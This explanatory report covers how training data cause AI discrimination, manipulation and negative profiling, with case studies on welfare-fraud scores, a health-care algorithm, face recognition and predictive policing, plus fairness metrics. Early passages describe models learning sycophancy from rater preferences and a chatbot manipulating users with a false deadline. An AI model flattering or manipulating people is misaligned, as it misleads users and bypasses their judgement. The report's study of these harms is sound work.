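# Discrimination, manipulation and negative profiling in AI training data, and how they are prevented

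## How training data can lead an AI system to harm people

Training data are the examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns, such as records of past decisions, text from the web, sample answers and people's ratings of answers. The system derives its rules for scoring a job applicant or finishing a sentence from these examples, not from a programmer's instructions, so a fault in the examples can become a fault in the rules. The system may then disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, age or disability, which is discrimination. It may influence its users in ways that bypass their judgement, which is manipulation. Or it may mark some people as suspect and expose them to worse treatment, which is called negative profiling in this report.

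### What the systems learn from

The simplest kind of training data is the labelled record. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a bank that builds a credit-scoring system from its files on previous borrowers. Each row is one borrower. Some columns, called features, describe the person (occupation, income, age). Another column holds the label, the answer the system learns to predict, which here is whether the person repaid. A second bank might instead use its loan officers' decisions, "approved" or "rejected", as the label. The choice matters a good deal, because the second bank's system would learn to predict the officers' judgments rather than whether borrowers repay.

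Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages and from other material. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). With text, the model mostly practises predicting the next word, such as the one that follows "The nurse picked up". Nobody has to label the examples, because the next word in the text serves as the answer.

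Post-training then shapes how the model responds, using smaller and more deliberately chosen sets of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, such as a question about a tenancy deposit paired with a good reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two replies to the same question and a rater marks the better one. Developers use many of these judgements, called preference data, to reward the kind of reply that raters favour.

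### Why a model copies an unfair pattern

A model starts with arbitrary weights, the internal numbers it uses to make predictions, so its first predictions are useless. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode whatever patterns in the examples help predict the answers. The algorithm does not check why a pattern holds or whether using it is defensible.

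Suppose a bank's officers approved 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and nothing in the applicants' finances explains the difference. A model that ignores sex does best by giving everyone a 65% chance of approval. Its average squared error (the squared difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over all applicants) is 0.2275. A model that gives men 80% and women 50% has an error of only 0.205. Because the officers' prejudice makes sex a useful predictor of approval, training pushes the weights towards the second model, just as it would push them towards using income if income predicted approval.

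Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids unfavourable treatment. Deleting the column for sex stops a model from using it directly, but the model can still learn from other columns that are correlated with sex. Suppose that 60 of the 100 women work part-time and only 10 of the 100 men, and that the officers ignored hours. The approval rate in the records will still be 54% for part-timers and 71% for full-timers, because most of the part-timers are women. A model that receives only working hours will learn that difference, and its predictions will average 61% for women and 69% for men. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 8 but becomes harder to see.

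Working hours act here as a proxy, which is a feature or combination of features that reveals a protected attribute without naming it. The ICO uses the same example for a model that recommends redundancies, and adds that AI systems have this problem more often than older statistical methods because they use more features and can detect complicated combinations of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 case in which removing gendered terms did not fix Amazon's hiring tool, because the model found other proxies. Amazon's data were accurate, but they recorded a biased past. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a medical school's admissions system with the same defect, which learned which applicants to favour from earlier discriminatory human decisions.

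An AI system can also treat people unfairly because its training data includes too few people like them, a fault called underrepresentation. If few women applied for loans in the past, a bank's model will mostly fit the patterns that predict repayment among men. The ICO points out that the model may then underestimate how likely women are to repay, even if the women in the data repaid more reliably than the men. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggest that systematically wrong labels and proxies are more serious causes of harm, so underrepresentation may deserve less attention, although it is probably the fault most people think of first.

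Language models absorb regularities in their training text. If the pretraining text mostly calls nurses "she", the model will guess "she" because that guess is more often right in that text. Problems in preference data can be harder to see. Raters, like most people, enjoy hearing that they are right. If they tend to mark the agreeable answer as the better one, the model learns to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy.

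Researchers disagree about how much of the flattery in present models comes from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to the preferences themselves rather than to mistakes in learning from them, though the analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker link in three collections of ratings. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three models with open training recipes at successive stages. Flattery was largely in place by the end of pretraining and training on demonstrations, and preference training often added little. Three models are a small sample, but a developer who cleans only the ratings may well miss the data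 that causes most of the flattery.

### Discrimination, manipulation and profiling

European law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of that origin. Lowering an applicant's score because they are Roma would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. For example, a lender might require every applicant to have spent ten years at a national address, which disadvantages immigrants most. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American law makes a roughly similar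 distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Neither European definition requires intent to harm, so both can apply to decisions made by a model.

Manipulation is harder to define, because most attempts to influence people are harmless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot that recommends a pension fund and explains its fees and returns is using rational persuasion, but if it falsely adds that the offer closes in ten minutes, it is manipulating the customer. The false deadline is also deception, which the study treats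 as a special case of manipulation that involves deliberately causing a false belief. Manipulation differs from coercion, which removes options, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented.

The same researchers distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. Manipulation always wrongs people to some degree by bypassing their judgement, even if it fails. It does further damage if it changes their beliefs or behaviour in ways that hurt them. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or actions. Developers can therefore measure the harm in the process by counting manipulative phrases in a model's output, but the count gives them little information about the harm in the outcome.

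Unlike discrimination and manipulation, profiling does not necessarily harm anyone. The ICO's *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?* quotes the UK version of Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". The definition specifically mentions analysing or predicting someone's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements. A music service is profiling when it guesses what a listener will enjoy, as is a tax office when it guesses who is cheating.

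"Negative profiling" is a descriptive phrase for the second sort, not a legal term. It means profiling that exposes a person to suspicion, exclusion or worse treatment. The closest established term is "risk profiling", which Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines as assessing the likelihood that individuals or groups will break a law or rule. Negative profiling is slightly broader because it also includes an insurer or landlord using a prediction to turn someone away without suspecting them of anything.

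A critic has to show different things for each harm. To show discrimination, they have to compare the person harmed with someone else, real or hypothetical, who fared better. A manipulated user has a complaint even if the chatbot treats every other user the same way. A person wrongly singled out by a fraud score may suffer badly without belonging to any group that the law protects.

### A benefits-fraud score

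From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model and the data behind it for *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an investigation for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance, to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Officials referred the top 10% for investigation. Some people had their bank statements checked. Investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors.

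The training data covered people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The city had picked some of them at random and others through anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The data therefore reflected whom the city had chosen to investigate. About half the people in the data had a fraud label, compared with roughly 21% in a random sample of welfare recipients.

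This was profiling by the GDPR's definition, and it was negative profiling because a high score led to an investigation. It was very likely also discrimination. Braun and colleagues ran the model on two copies of the data, one in which everybody spoke poor Dutch and one in which everybody spoke it well. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be put in the high-risk group. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Gender was a separate input, which looks more like direct discrimination. Changing only the recorded gender from man to woman raised the average score by almost 0.02, a small but statistically significant amount.

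Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the investigators could not check whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. But the city accepted the overall findings and reported that its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

Companies can also use profiles to choose whom to manipulate. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, give the example of an algorithm that finds people in low-income postcodes and shows them advertisements for predatory financial products. Where postcode correlates with ethnicity, the same campaign may also discriminate.

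### Causes outside the data

Some of this harm comes from the choice of what the system should predict, rather than from the data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) sets out a list by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst in which the definition of the target comes first, followed by the labelling and collection of data, the selection of features, and proxies. Amnesty International argues that even flawless data will yield discriminatory results if the objective directs scrutiny at marginalised people, and it wants states to ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. One can doubt the ban and still accept the point about objectives. Even if a model predicted welfare recipients' reporting errors perfectly, inspectors using it would still investigate only welfare recipients.

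A developer who compares models only by overall accuracy may also choose a less fair one. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an example of two lines that separate "hire" from "reject" in the same data. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first is equally accurate for both groups of applicants, while the second is more accurate for one group.

Harm can also arise from the decision threshold, the score above which a system's output leads to action against a person. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, for which the city set the threshold at 0.56. More than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had ordinarily flagged about 7% of recipients. In a live pilot in 2023, the model flagged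 too many people, and too many of them wrongly. Lighthouse Reports takes this as a sign that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed by raising it. The pilot also revealed a bias against applicants with Dutch nationality, which was harder to explain and needed a different fix.

Finally, harm can depend on how people use a system's output. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "deployment bias" for harm that arises in the step from prediction to decision, often because engineers designed a system as if its output would be the final decision, but officials treat it as advice. The same fraud score could lead to a letter that helps a claimant correct a form, or to a home visit. The results of using a model can also become training data. Rotterdam retrained its model every year with the results of investigations that the model had prompted,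 so people it had flagged before were more likely to appear among the next year's examples.

### The order of the work

Prevention starts with finding the fault, because data that leaves people out needs a different correction from data with bad labels. The next step is to measure how the fault affects each group, which requires deciding what counts as fair. It also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Many organisations have no record of their applicants' ethnicity or health, so they have to obtain sensitive data or find a substitute. It makes sense to correct the training data only after this measurement. A trial in real use follows, because a model can behave differently there than it did in testing, as Amsterdam discovered.

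Article 10 of the EU AI Act follows much the same order for the systems it classes as high-risk. It starts with design choices and the origin of the data, then covers labelling and assumptions about what the data measure, and ends with the examination for bias and the measures against it. Legal compliance comes last because it draws on evidence from all the earlier steps, but the law already applies when a developer first asks to see somebody's ethnicity.

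## Finding the causes of discrimination in a dataset

An auditor examining training data can check what the label measures, which features reveal a protected attribute, who is missing, and whether an earlier version of the system helped produce the records. The label comes first because an unfair label makes the later checks unreliable. Adding more people from a disadvantaged group does not help if their labels are wrong, and testing on held-out records from the same source will not expose the error because those records have the same kind of label.

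### What the label measures

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial software to pick the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, along with its inputs, its label and the patients' medical records. Outsiders hardly ever get to see all of these together.

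Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th. If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

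The problem came from the software's label, which was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Race was not an input. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar spending. At the median score, it was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that forecast spending accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were, so making it more accurate would not have fixed the problem.

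To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
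| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When the algorithm predicted illness instead of spending, the share of Black patients nearly doubled, but its forecasts of spending were somewhat worse. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

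A simulation in the same paper replaces healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups are equally ill at the margin. This would raise the Black share of the patients whom the software selects automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the gap in the original software and was not achieved by changing the label.

Review by doctors also corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and the figure would have been 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

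*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have approved spending as a reliable, well-measured quantity. An inspector also has to ask what must happen before a real need is recorded in the label. For spending, a patient has to notice the illness, get an appointment and persuade a doctor to order treatment. If one group is more likely to drop out at any of these steps, the label will understate its need. Other labels can be examined in the same way. An arrest requires a crime but also a police officer nearby, and a good rating from a supervisor requires good work and a supervisor who recognises it.

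The inspector can then compare the suspect label with a second measure of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with diagnoses and blood tests. This doesn't have to take a huge dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity identified the least biased of the same three labels using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients.

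### Which features reveal a protected attribute

Deleting the protected attribute leaves its proxies in place, such as working hours in the bank example. Even features that are each weak clues can reveal the attribute when combined. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men have some habit, such as shopping at a particular chain. Guessing a customer's sex from that habit alone is right 60% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. With eleven unrelated habits of the same kind, guessing "woman" for anyone who has most of them is right 75% of the time. With 101 habits, it is right about 98% of the time. A column for sex therefore adds little to what a model can infer from a few hundred other inputs.

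Deleting a protected attribute such as race from a dataset also removes evidence of discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients only because the hospital had recorded race. It is usually better to withhold the attribute from the model but keep it separately for testing.

Features can reveal a protected attribute in combination, so checking them one at a time will miss many proxies. A better test is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the same inputs as the real model. If it succeeds, the inputs contain information about the attribute, and the real model can use it too.

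The classifier gives each person a score for how likely they are to be a woman. Its success is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man. For example, if three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two men score 0.6 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because, in a company where 95% of staff are men, a classifier that always predicts "man" is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

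In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues ran this test on several standard research datasets. The AUC for ethnicity was 0.68 in American employment records. For sex, it was 0.93 in income records and 0.998 in chest X-rays. The X-rays show the weakness of deletion especially clearly, because an image has no column for sex to delete.

In tabular data, an inspector can find which features reveal a protected attribute by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the other features. The inspector then removes the feature most strongly correlated with the attribute and retrains the classifier, repeating until the AUC falls to about 0.5, the level of chance. A high AUC shows only that a model could use the attribute. Whether using it improves the model's predictions depends largely on the labels.

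### Which faults do the most damage

To compare the faults, Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets. Five were tables covering income, employment, credit, reoffending and violent crime, and two were collections of medical images. In some runs the researchers removed part or all of a disadvantaged group. In others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones to imitate label bias, in which labels are systematically wrong or unfavourable for one group. They left the test data unchanged, so any change in the results had to come from the damage. They used fairly simple models for the tables and neural networks for the images, and ran each experiment ten times.

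The table below shows the gap in true positive rate between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable true label whom the model also labels favourably. The income data appear twice because the researchers tested them for both sex and marital status.

| Data and attribute | Proxy AUC | Gap with original data | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
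|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income (Adult), marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime (Crime), ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income (Adult), sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Credit (German), age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
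| Reoffending (Compas), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment (Folktables), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the group entirely made the gap significantly worse in only two of the eight cases. In the income data, removing 80% of the women barely changed the gap (from 0.08 to 0.09), and it widened noticeably only when all the women were removed. Changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels to unfavourable widened the gap as much as removing all the women.

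Proxies help to explain why flipped labels hurt some groups so much more than others. If the inputs reveal who belongs to a group, the model can wrongly learn that its members rarely deserve the good outcome, and apply this to them alone. The four cases with a proxy AUC above 0.9 had the four largest gaps. In the employment data, where proxies were weak, the model could not tell the groups apart as well, and its true positive rate fell for the advantaged group too. That kept the gap small, but I would not call those labels harmless, because the model was wrong about more people.

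The two faults also interact with representation. When a fifth of the favourable labels were flipped, in six of the eight cases leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data produced a smaller gap than including it. Most of those differences were within the noise, so they don't justify excluding any group. They do mean that collecting more records from a group can widen the gap if nobody has checked the labels. In all these experiments, the researchers treated the original labels as correct, although some, such as the reoffending records, are very likely biased themselves.

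From this work Ceccon and colleagues developed the Data Bias Profile, a set of three numbers that a developer can calculate from a dataset without having an unbiased one for comparison:

- The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. The income data are 68% male, so the value for sex is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.
- The separation difference looks for label bias. The developer trains a model on the data and checks how often it ranks people with favourable labels above people with unfavourable ones. Suppose it does so for 85% of pairs of men and 75% of pairs of women, a difference of 0.10. Suppose also that it ranks a favourable man above an unfavourable woman 90% of the time, but a favourable woman above an unfavourable man only 70% of the time, a difference of 0.20. The separation difference is the average, 0.15.
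- The proxy AUC is the test described above.

In trials with injected faults, each number rose with the fault it was meant to detect and changed little with the others, although the separation difference barely moved on the reoffending data. The profile may also indicate whether removing a feature will help. Removing the single most correlated feature greatly reduced unfairness in the income data, where the profile showed strong proxies for marital status, but did almost nothing in the employment data, where it showed weak proxies.

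The profile has no thresholds, so it can show that one dataset looks worse than another but not that either is acceptable. It handles two groups at a time, covers only three kinds of fault, and cannot distinguish a biased label from a real difference between groups. It would probably have missed the fault in the health-care software, because the separation difference detects labels that are harder to predict for one group, and medical spending was about as predictable for Black patients as for white ones. People using the profile therefore still need to ask what the label means.

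### Who is missing

The finding that missing groups often matter little seems to conflict with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known studies of algorithmic bias. The study tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

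Existing test sets had helped to hide the problem because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned, 79.6% in one benchmark and 86.2% in another. Only 4.4% of the subjects in the first benchmark were darker-skinned women, so a program could have failed on every one of them and still scored above 95%. *Gender Shades* showed that error rates differed between groups and that test sets included too few darker-skinned people. It did not examine the companies' training data, so it could not show that a shortage of darker-skinned faces there had caused the errors.

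Later evidence suggests that unbalanced training data was at least part of the cause. Microsoft quickly and dramatically improved its program's results for Black women by balancing its data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. For *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Tadesse (2025) built a training set with equal shares for 189 combinations of age, race and gender. Training on this set cut the largest gap in true positive rates between racial groups by more than half compared with the next-best dataset, with little loss of accuracy.

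Face recognition is a different task, in which the system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its errors have fallen steeply, but the differences between groups remain large. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 results from NIST, the American standards institute. Among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap is closer to 1.5 times in practice. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences persisted in the results published in September 2026.

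It is uncertain how much training data explains these gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that false matches vary between groups even when the pictures are good, and names underrepresentation in training data as a possible reason. Algorithms from East Asia have done better on East Asian faces, and Western ones on white faces, which supports this explanation. But the Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which balanced data did not produce equal results, and some in which less balanced data produced fairer results.

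Images may also differ between groups even when each group has the same number of them. One dataset with equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces consistently showed the Asian and Indian faces at a larger size. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) makes the related point that a model learns much more from some images of a group than from others, so balancing the number of images may not give the fairest result.

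British police run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm they used. At one of its looser settings, searches wrongly returned someone for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) announced a replacement that could run without significant differences between groups. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm still had problems with bias, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

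Representation seems to matter most when a model has to learn something about a group that it cannot learn from data about other groups. Income and debts may predict repayment similarly for men and women, so a credit model can learn most of what it needs to know about women from records of men. But a face recognition system has to learn to tell West African women apart, and photographs of Finnish men help little with that. This reading of the evidence is plausible but not an established rule. For instance, removing every darker-skinned patient from the skin images barely changed the gap.

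A developer can test whether more records from a group would reduce a model's errors on that group. They train the model once with half of the group's records and once with all of them, then compare its errors on the group's members in the test data. If the errors are lower with all the records, adding more will probably help; otherwise, the effort is better spent on the labels. The test data also need enough people from every group, and Ceccon and colleagues recommend giving testing priority over training when carefully labelled records are scarce. Developers should compare each group's share of the dataset with its share of the population the system will affect, including groups defined by several attributes, such as older Black women.

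### Whether the system shapes its own training data

Some people are missing from a dataset because of the system's own decisions. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the work of only the people it hires. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out what can happen when such records go back into training, using the example of software that decides where police should patrol based on crime records.

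Suppose district A has a crime rate of 10%, meaning that one patrol in ten there finds a crime, and district B has a rate of 11%. A fair division would send 52% of patrols to B, in line with its share of crime. In a simplified version of the model, the police make 1,000 patrols a year. They split the first year's patrols evenly between the districts, then divide each later year's patrols according to the crimes they found the year before.

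| Year | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of crimes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 52% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 55% |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 | 57% |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 | 72% |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The first year's records are correct. The problem starts in the second year, when B has both a slightly higher crime rate and more officers looking for crime, and the software counts the two effects together. This happens even though the crime rates never change and nobody falsifies anything.

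The original model is an urn that contains one ball for every past record, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour, put the ball back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that with rates of 10% in district A and 11% in district B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100% over time. If the two rates are equal, the long-run division of patrols is random. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely, so two identical districts may end up with very different records.

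Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the police patrol. If reports and patrols count equally, the researchers' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in this example, close to the correct 52.4%. But the formula assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, and the researchers cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

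One remedy is to discount crime records according to how heavily the police patrolled each district. If 90% of patrols go to district B and 10% to district A, the developer discards 90% of the crimes that patrols found in B and 10% of those they found in A. With 99 crimes found in B and 10 in A, this leaves 9.9 and 9, which is the true ratio of 11 to 10. In simulations with data from Oakland and an algorithm from PredPol, a commercial policing product, this correction brought the predictions close to the right rates on average, though they remained noisy. It would not correct for officers who are quicker to record an offence in one district than in the other.

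Which group such a loop harms depends on the place, so an inspector should look for loops without assuming whom they harm. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found loops in simulations of Baltimore, but when the software used all crime records, the loops mostly concentrated police in white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. In the simulations, predictive policing amplified bias faster than the older method of sending patrols to known hot spots, but it was fairer and more accurate on average.

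A developer can look for the causes of discrimination by checking how each record came to exist. If fraud investigators chose cases by a model's score, for example, their findings provide little information about the people with low scores whom they didn't investigate. Investigating a small random sample of cases, regardless of score, gives the developer results to compare with the rest.

### What the documentation should record

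Much of this inspection is impossible if nobody wrote down where the data came from. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru and colleagues proposed that the creators of a dataset should answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Most such schemes ask for descriptions in words, and Ceccon and colleagues suggest adding the figures from a Data Bias Profile. For finding the causes of discrimination, the most useful entries are these:

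- The quantity the label records, the quantity the decision actually concerns, and the other labels the developers considered. "Spending next year, as a stand-in for need" would have given a reviewer of the health-care software something to question.
- Who assigned the labels, under what instructions, and how often they disagreed about members of each group.
- How a person came to be in the data, including anyone whom an earlier decision kept out.
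- The number of people in each group and combination of groups, with the number of favourable labels, and whether people stated their own group or someone else guessed it.
- Differences in how the data were gathered, such as cameras, lighting or the office that filled in the form.
- The proxy AUC for each protected attribute, and the features that contributed most to it.
- A mark on every record that exists because of a model's output, with the version of the model and the score it gave.

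Developers have to make the last entry at the time, because they can seldom reconstruct it later. They also need to recalculate the headcounts and the proxy AUC each time they retrain the model, since new records may change both.

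## Measuring discrimination and choosing a fairness measure

Auditors measure discrimination by comparing a model's decisions, or its mistakes, across groups. They can make this comparison in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 400 would repay. Group B has 400, of whom 200 would repay. The bank trained its model on loan officers' past approvals, and the model makes these decisions:

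| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 320 | 100 |
| Would repay, rejected | 80 | 100 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 20 |
| Would default, rejected | 160 | 180 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

A "positive" here is an approval. The common measures are all ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
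| True positive rate (TPR) | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 20% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TPR and (1 − FPR) | 80% | 70% |

A creditworthy applicant from group B has good reason to complain about the 50%. But the bank could point to the 83.3% in the last column and reply that it already accepts a slightly worse repayment record from group B than from group A.

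### What each measure protects

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. It protects access to a loan or job regardless of what the records imply about who deserves it, so it suits people who distrust those records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends it where the outcome is desirable and reliable labels are hard to get, as in hiring and credit. Reweighing, a way of correcting training data, is meant to produce the same kind of equality.

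The best-known test of selection rates is the American four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact". For the loans, the approval rates are 30% for group B and 60% for group A, a ratio of 0.5. Group B would need 192 approvals instead of 120 to reach four-fifths. The rule covers jobs rather than loans, and the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The 80% threshold is still a common rule of thumb, but even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would fall below it for these loans. Such a model would approve 67% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.75.

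Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. It protects people who deserve the good outcome, and an applicant who knows she would repay a loan would probably choose it. It also suits medicine, where the diagnosis is often fairly reliable and a missed illness does great harm. However, the measure uses the labels as given, so if past discrimination made some people in group B less able to repay, it does not help them.

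The false positive rate is the share of people who would default but are predicted to repay. A low rate protects the bank from losses and applicants from debts they cannot repay, so group B arguably does better on this measure. Equalised odds is stricter because it requires both the true and the false positive rates to match. Guidance from the ICO (2023) mistakenly describes the extra condition as an equal chance of wrongly predicting default for people who would repay. Equal true positive rates already guarantee that. The extra condition is an equal chance of wrongly predicting repayment for people who would default.

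Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values across groups. It protects whoever relies on the decision, such as a lender who wants approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay. Police forces use the same quantity when they compare "hit rates", the share of searches that find something.

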